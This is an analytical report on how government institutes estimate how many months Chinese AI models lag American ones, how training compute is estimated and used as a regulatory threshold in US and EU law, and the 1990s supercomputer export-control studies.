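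This conversion works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. In May, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800, a 460-point gap that corresponds to a 14-fold difference in the odds of solving a task. On PortBench, where the two models scored 78% and 44%, the odds differ only by a factor of 4.5. Both figures can be right, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose two models always solve the easy half of a test, and on the hard half one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 61%, a 14-fold difference in odds. Their averages are then 55% and 80.5%, which differ in odds by a factor of only 3.4.

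### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's capability against its release date and counts a model as a frontier model if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, would qualify because CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI fits a straight line to each country's frontier models by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. In July, it fitted the lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because that was when frontier models began to support reasoning (working through a problem before answering).

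The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart from the Chinese model back to the American line. It equals the gap in points divided by the rate of American progress. In the invented example, the 200-point gap is a lag of 8 months if the American frontier gains 300 points a year, and 6 months if it gains 400.

The same gap in points equals fewer months when the leader is improving faster. V4 Pro came out one day after GPT-5.5 and scored 460 points lower. At 300 to 400 points a year, that gap would be a lag of 14 to 18 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months implies much faster progress, roughly 54 points a month since the previous August. An official who assumes that an eight-month lag means two similar models will underestimate how different these were.

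CAISI puts V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 points, a 95% interval. At 54 points a month, that is an uncertainty of about two weeks in either direction. For the trend lines, the July chart shades a 95% confidence band, and CAISI rejects any straight line that leaves it. Neither the interval nor the band includes error from the choice of benchmarks, which is larger.

### The results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The table shows where V4 Pro fell behind in CAISI's May evaluation. The domain figures are simple means of CAISI's rounded scores, in percent. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

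| Domain (number of benchmarks) | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (1) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering (2) | 59 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Natural sciences (2) | 82 | 81.5 | 87.5 |
| Abstract reasoning (1) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics (3) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| Mean of the five domains | 63.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 |
| Position on CAISI's scale | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

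V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in mathematics, but was well behind in cyber, software and abstract reasoning. Overall, CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Using a separate statistical model fitted only to the cyber benchmarks, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so by these comparisons it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

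### Similar scores, different matches

The two Chinese models have very similar scores in the July report, so it is odd that CAISI matched them to American models released four months apart. The drop in the estimated American lead from eight months to six over two months may therefore not mean that China narrowed the gap.

Eight benchmarks have scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and on seven of them the scores differ by about two points or less. On the eighth, a set of 285 hacking puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 leads by 39% to 32%, but V4 Pro's score is an estimate from a subset of the puzzles. If each domain gets equal weight, as in May, GLM-5.2's average on the shared benchmarks is about 2.3 points higher.

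The May table can be used to convert differences in average score roughly into points on CAISI's scale. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 7.7 percentage points in the average and 199 points on the scale, and GPT-5.5 led it by 20 and 460, so one percentage point corresponded to about 25 scale points. GLM-5.2's lead of 2.3 percentage points then comes to fewer than 60 scale points, or about one month of American progress. The estimate is approximate because CAISI refitted the scale in July, but it leaves most of the four months unexplained.

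One possible cause is the change in tests. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, on which V4 Pro has no score. The effect of dropping ARC-AGI-2 is hard to guess. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on it, but a score in the forties may still have been good for a model at V4 Pro's overall level. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that V4 Pro's score matched those of closed models from November 2025, and the analysis's author agreed that this sounded right. That would be a lag of five months, shorter than CAISI's overall figure.

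Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests could also matter. GLM-5.2 gained 5 to 10% from it, and without that gain the model's four-domain average would fall by 1.2 to 2.4 points, which is at least half of its lead over V4 Pro.

Dating a model by naming a single similar one is also imprecise. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scores GPT-5 at 150.0 (interval 146.4 to 157.6) and GPT-5.2 at 153.7 (150.9 to 161.2). A Chinese model that scored where these intervals overlap could reasonably be called similar to either. If CAISI had matched both Chinese models to GPT-5, the lags would have been about 8 months for V4 Pro and 10 for GLM-5.2, compared with about 4 and 6 if it had matched both to GPT-5.2.

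The apparent gain of two months is therefore not good evidence that China is catching up. The July table has no row for the scale, so CAISI could help by publishing both models' positions from the July fit.

### Estimates from other sources

DeepSeek's own technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, puts V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI said that DeepSeek's numbers made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, and contrasted this with its own estimate of eight months. DeepSeek's stated estimate is closer to CAISI's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* calls DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of roughly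 seven months, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model felt further behind than DeepSeek claimed.

Epoch estimated, also in May 2026, that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Unlike CAISI's chart, this estimate doesn't compare China with the United States, so a closed Chinese model would count as Chinese in CAISI's comparison and as closed in Epoch's. The distinction has made little difference lately because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and got essentially the same results back to July 2024.

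The rule for dating the lag makes more difference. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model only has to beat the leader in 5% of the simulated datasets that Epoch draws from its benchmark scores. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

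Epoch also measures a lag from the date a given level was surpassed, while CAISI measures it from the release of a similar model. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, had an index score of 151.6, just above GPT-5's and below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind when measured from GPT-5's release, but about five months behind when measured from the release of the first model to beat its score, assuming that was Gemini 3 Pro. These different starting points could explain much of the apparent disagreement between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four. The two also did not test the same models, since Epoch's table lists V4 Pro without an index score.

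UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which is five months older. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

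CAISI's match of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks is the best supported of its matches, because UK AISI's short tasks gave the same result. The two institutes work together, but they used different cyber tasks.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, quoted by Willison | V4 Pro with the frontier | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with the US frontier | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
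| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | about 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 |

Some estimates conflict. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated lags from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on that index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which is three months older than GPT-5.4. Both methods match a model to an earlier one with the same overall capability, so the difference must come mainly from which tests they use and how they combine the results.

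Estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's May report portrays a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. Epoch's average lag for open models rose from three months, in an October 2025 estimate, to four. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The cyber result is compatible with the others, but a general gap can't be both widening and steady. None of these trends is secure, because the changes are only a month or two and the uncertainties are at least as large. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is within UK AISI's range but gives no sign of further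 narrowing.

Stanford estimated a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models on a leaderboard, but converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores rise. If the leaderboard uses Elo-type ratings, even the percentage is arbitrary. A leader with 1,500 points would be about 40 ahead of a rival with 2.7% fewer, and would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave that win rate unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6%.

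Leaderboards can also measure something different from what security tests measure. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models by users' preferences. That month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where it averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. People may well prefer a model's code for everyday work even if the model is poor at attacking a browser.

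All of these estimates date a model from its release or its appearance in a public ranking. Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. If OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-5 internally three months before August 2025, V4 Pro's lag in development would be three months longer, unless DeepSeek also held its model back. A government should count from release to assess what the public or a criminal can use, but not to assess the state of a rival's research.

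### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out picking tests because of how V4 Pro scored on them. Critics can still object that it chose benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly, since anyone who follows the field can roughly predict which kinds of test favour which developers. CAISI also chose to weight each domain equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted for a fifth of the total, as much as the three mathematics tests together.

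Two of the nine benchmarks in the May table, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, were held-out tests. Without them, V4 Pro's average deficit against Opus 4.6 falls from 7.7 points to 4.0. CAISI defends held-out tests on the ground that models can't have trained on them. The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks supports the idea that they matter. It found that open models matched closed models' earlier scores after 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months therefore roughly matches the lag on private tests, while DeepSeek's three to six months is closer to the lag on public ones.

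The larger figure could still be wrong. Outside testers often run open models through hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. It is harder to rule out inflated scores for the American models, because CAISI's questions pass through outside cloud services when it tests them but never reach DeepSeek. ARC-AGI-2's questions may also have reached a limited number of outside parties. If any questions leaked into training, the American models would be more likely to benefit. Even so, held-out tests seem the better guide for security decisions, because an attacker's target will not be in the training data either.

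The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability is more doubtful. Under the formula, a more capable model is more likely to solve any given task. Opus 4.6 was 199 points above V4 Pro, so it should have had about three times the odds of solving each mathematics problem, yet V4 Pro scored higher on all three mathematics tests. The differences were only one to five points on small sets of problems, but they were in the opposite direction from the formula's prediction. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Such a model can predict most results well and still be wrong about the domain an official cares about. The separate cyber fit in July partly addressed this problem, and its estimate differed from the overall lag by two months.

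The lag does not account for cost. CAISI gives models equal token budgets, although the price of a token varies greatly. It reported costs separately, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI found a much larger cost difference between V4 Pro and frontier models with similar cyber ability. A 100-million-token attempt on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. But against easier targets, a cheap model that is eight months behind may be more dangerous than an expensive frontier model.

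In a post on measurement science, CAISI wrote that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurements are valid. The same criticism applies to describing a rival as "months behind" until CAISI publishes the more detailed account of its method that it promised in May.

### Looking back and looking forward

Officials usually want to know when a rival will match today's best American models. A lag in months instead measures how long ago American models could do what the rival's model does now, which is easier to determine. *How far behind are open models* illustrates the difference with DeepSeek's R1, which in January 2025 reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. The same 4.3 months describes how far behind R1 was in January and how long DeepSeek would take to catch up from September 2024,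 but nobody could have measured it in September.

When progress is uneven, a rival's current lag may not show how long it will take to match the newest models. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 to be four months behind, but warns that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Results from Kimi K3 have since been mixed. In July it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On ExploitBench, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

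## Estimating the computation used to train a model

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, while CAISI can measure its lag only afterward. Anyone with the right information can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it.

### From the model's design

The estimate from design needs only two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

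Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. It multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how changing each parameter would have improved the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Each takes about as many operations as that layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations. Adjusting the parameters takes few operations by comparison, because the program does it only once per batch.

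Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total for its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

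The formula leaves out most of the computation used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this omission makes little difference when the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent one token, is much larger than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384. By the paper's formula, the omitted computation adds about 4% to the estimate for this model on texts of 8,192 tokens, but about 67% on texts of 131,072. Developers usually do most of their training on shorter texts, so the error is normally small.

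### Total and active parameters

Counting all the parameters can cause a much larger error with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. *N* should be the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token, because the others add no computation for that token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses active parameters in its estimates.

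DeepSeek's technical report gives V4 Pro 1.6 trillion parameters in total, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general data. The company's model card, published by DeepSeek (2026) in April, confirms both parameter counts but gives no figure for compute. The two possible calculations are:

- with active parameters, 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
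- with total parameters, 6 × (1.6 × 10¹²) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The wrong figure is about 33 times too high and would put V4 Pro well above every threshold now in law. The right figure is 3% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, the lowest for advanced models. It covers only pre-training, so V4 Pro's total could be above or below that threshold.

### From the hardware

The other method multiplies what the chips could have done by the share that they actually did:

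*C* = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the average fraction of that rate that chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose a developer trains the same 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, utilisation is 40%, and the run lasts 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds:

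16,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (6.05 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 70-day duration was chosen to make the two methods agree, but the other inputs are realistic. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. An outsider who knew every input except utilisation could therefore only narrow the total to between 2.9 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵.

The peak rate also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong format.

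A developer with full records can use each method to check the other. The calculation from design misses any work that its two inputs leave out, such as training on extra data after the main run. The hardware calculation is more likely to overcount, for example if staff used some of the chips for tests or another model.

### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

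In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since Executive Order 14409, the federal government has selected models for early testing based on their cyber capability instead.

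State laws still use compute thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Under the law, a state agency reviews the definitions every year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

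### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced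 models.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins, so the notice may arrive months before there is anything to test.

| Text | Threshold (operations) | Main consequence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
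| Proposed BIS rule | 10²⁶ | Quarterly reports | Not final when the order ended |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force, with fines possible |
| Commission guidelines | 10²³ | Indication that a model is general-purpose | In use |

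The European duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed some other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

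The 10²⁵ figure may change. The Commission included a review of the compute threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

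### What the Commission counts

The total depends on which computation the developer counts. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
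| Training other models whose parameters the developer builds into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

Developers may use either estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used just over the threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission still asks developers to give two significant figures in their notifications, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

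Even a 30% margin of error can be hard to meet using hardware records if nobody has measured utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, the top of Epoch's typical range. One of the models in these examples used 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at that rate. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 40% lower, outside the permitted margin.

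The guidelines also appear to contain a mistake about attention. A footnote says the design formula is suitable if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the text's length. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, instead compared the model's width with a twelfth of the text's length. Any model with a billion parameters passes the Commission's version even on a text of a million tokens, so developers can't use it to tell when attention adds substantially to the computation.

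A company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3 405B would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore expose its customers to legal duties they would otherwise avoid.

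### Does compute predict capability?

The argument for a compute threshold has three premises: compute predicts capability, capability predicts risk, and a developer can know the compute in advance. Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

Training compute is a fairly good indicator of capability among models built in the same period with similar methods, but a much weaker one across periods. Llama 3 405B used almost four times as much compute as V4 Pro's pre-training, yet CAISI found V4 Pro similar in capability to GPT-5, which came out more than a year after Llama 3 405B. On these totals, the EU threshold would cover Llama 3 405B but not V4 Pro, the stronger model.

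Gains in algorithmic efficiency explain part of this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 takes about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the interval gives a range of about 7 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵ and the study's data ended in 2023.

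Epoch AI found that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the typical amount rises from the EU threshold to the American one in about 19 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are behind the frontier, while smaller models below it reach capabilities that once worried legislators.

Four other developments weaken the link between compute and capability, or make the compute harder to count.

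During the reinforcement learning stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The Commission's example is a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the samples are equally long, generating them takes 200 units of computation and training on the 10 takes 60. The usual formula would count only the 60 units, or 23% of the total. The Commission's and California's rules both cover reinforcement learning, so the difficulty is counting its computation accurately.

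A small amount of this work would bring V4 Pro up to the EU threshold, because its pre-training total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP below it. Training on one trillion more tokens or generating three trillion would close that gap.

None of these thresholds counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer a question, although more of it can improve the answers considerably. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash performs comparably to the larger V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. By the same formula, Flash's pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of Pro's. Larger token budgets had the same effect in UK AISI's cyber tests. Legislators could not easily include this computation in a threshold, because the customer often decides how much to use.

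A developer distils a model by training it to imitate a stronger one. The Commission does not count the stronger model's training compute towards the new model's total. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Under the current guidelines, it could probably leave out the compute used to train the specialists. V4 Pro's training compute is only 3% away from the threshold, so including the specialists might determine whether the model exceeds it.

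**Synthetic data.** The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data if the data are private but not if they are public. It reasons that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. This is sensible, but two identical models can have different official totals if one developer publishes its data. A developer that buys outputs from another company's closed model is supposed to count the computation used to generate them, but it usually doesn't know how many active parameters that model has.

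### Risk and advance notice

Predicting risk from capability has the same weaknesses as any inference from a test score to a threat. The 2023 order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests that the relationship between capability and risk was understood to differ between fields.

The claim that a developer knows its compute in advance is the strongest of the three, at least for the main training run. Later stages are less predictable because staff may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. The Commission counts all of this work as part of the same model's lifecycle and tells developers to keep monitoring the total, even after release. A model can therefore pass the threshold after it goes on sale.

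### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these objections. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer examination, but should not decide what precautions a developer must take based on compute alone. Compute is easy to estimate, and a threshold exempts small companies because they cannot afford a training run near 10²⁵ FLOP.

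Under the AI Act, the developer of a harmless model that meets the threshold can present benchmark results and ask for an exemption. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, though it takes some of the developer's time and requires some staff at the regulator.

The answer is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter is supposed to find the models that need a closer look. The Commission can designate models individually, but only if someone notices them first. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds set in advance are likely to miss risks. V4 Pro supports her argument. A low compute total no longer shows that a model doesn't need examination, though a high total is a reasonable ground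 to examine one.

Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms, but it would then cover far more models and be much less useful as a filter. Alternatively, they could raise it to keep pace with frontier models and use capability tests to find capable smaller models. The second option seems better, though it requires an office with enough staff to test models whose developers have not notified anyone.

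### When the developer discloses nothing

An outsider can quickly estimate V4 Pro's training compute because DeepSeek published the model's active parameters and token count. Most leading American developers publish neither. For a closed model, an estimator may guess the active parameters from the speed and price of the service, and the token count from comparable models. The errors multiply, so if each guess could be wrong by a factor of two, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of four.

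The hardware method can also produce a wide range of estimates. Suppose an estimator believes that a company used 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50% utilisation. The lowest values give 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest give 5.1 × 10²⁶, almost seven times as much. The American threshold of 10²⁶ lies inside this range. If the errors in chip count, training time and utilisation are independent, they are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, and a more realistic range is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶, entirely above the threshold. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who overestimates the size of a project could easily overestimate both the number of chips and the training time.

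Epoch AI fills in missing values from comparable models of the same period. It has few good comparisons for utilisation, since only 22 models in one of its analyses had an estimate of it. Epoch's database also grades each estimate by confidence. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30, each as a 90% interval. If an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ is graded "likely", the true value could be anywhere from half the EU threshold to five times the American one.

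These estimates are accurate enough to show that training compute has grown by many factors of ten over many years, but they can rarely establish whether a model near a threshold is above it.

Analysts could also estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, based on how much compute models with similar scores normally need. This method assumes that compute predicts capability, so analysts cannot use the estimates to test that assumption.

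Neither the developers nor outside researchers appear to have published a training computation figure for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can be fairly sure from the size of the companies' data centres that some of these models were trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they cannot say how much more, or check how a developer counted reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The AI Office can demand the developer's calculations and assumptions, but the public cannot.

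## Foreign availability and the supercomputer studies of the 1990s

Export controls on computers have traditionally depended on a machine's speed, not on the total work done to train a model. Officials therefore had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers caught up with it. In 1995, the US Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study of where to set the limit. The government relaxed its rules in January 1996. Two years later, Congress had its investigative arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO), audit the decision, and GAO published its findings in *Export Controls* (1998).

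### Measuring a supercomputer

The official measure of computer speed was composite theoretical performance (CTP), a rate like FLOP/s, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States and its Cold War allies adopted it in 1990 because a count of floating-point operations left out other kinds of arithmetic and did not distinguish long numbers from short ones.

Officials rated a computing element by multiplying its operations per second by (1/3 + *w*/96), where *w* is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. When a machine's elements shared memory, the fastest counted in full and the others at 75%.

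Cray's C90 supercomputer shows the effect of this rule. It had a CTP of about 1,437 MTOPS with one processor, 10,625 with eight and 21,125 with sixteen, so each extra processor added about 1,312. The formula gave the sixteenth processor the same weight as the second, but for many programs it is less useful because processors spend time waiting for data from one another.

The problem was worse for networks of cheap computers, which had no approved CTP rating. In one experiment, 16 IBM workstations rated at about 40 MTOPS each ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of a single Cray processor rated at 500. The workstations' ratings add up to about 640 MTOPS, but on this task they performed like a machine rated at about 125. In brute-force codebreaking, where each workstation can try its own share of the keys, they would have come close to the full 640, so no single rating could describe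 the network's value for both tasks.

Thresholds in MTOPS also went out of date quickly. In 1991, the American and Japanese governments defined a supercomputer as any machine of at least 195 MTOPS. By 1998, a personal computer with a Pentium II chip could reach 408 MTOPS.

### What counts as foreign availability

A government that stops its own companies from selling something gains little if the buyer can get it elsewhere. The Export Administration Act, the American law behind these controls, called this foreign availability. As GAO summarised the Act, a product has foreign availability if it meets all of these conditions:

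- The countries under control can get it from sources outside the United States.
- They can get it without restriction.
- The foreign product is available in sufficient quantity and is comparable in quality to the American one.
- As a result, the control cannot achieve its purpose.

A Japanese supercomputer would not establish foreign availability if Japan also refused to license its sale to China, and neither would a few slow prototypes built in China.

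Foreign availability differs from uncontrollability. The Stanford researchers called computers uncontrollable when governments and manufacturers could no longer keep track of them at a tolerable cost. Export controls fail when an American workstation passes through three dealers to a weapons laboratory, even if no foreign company makes anything like it. Much of the later dispute arose because people treated evidence about one as if it settled the other.

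### The Stanford method

The study's authors were Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control. They had about three months. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if three premises hold:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require powerful computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
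- Powerful computers have features that make it possible to control them.

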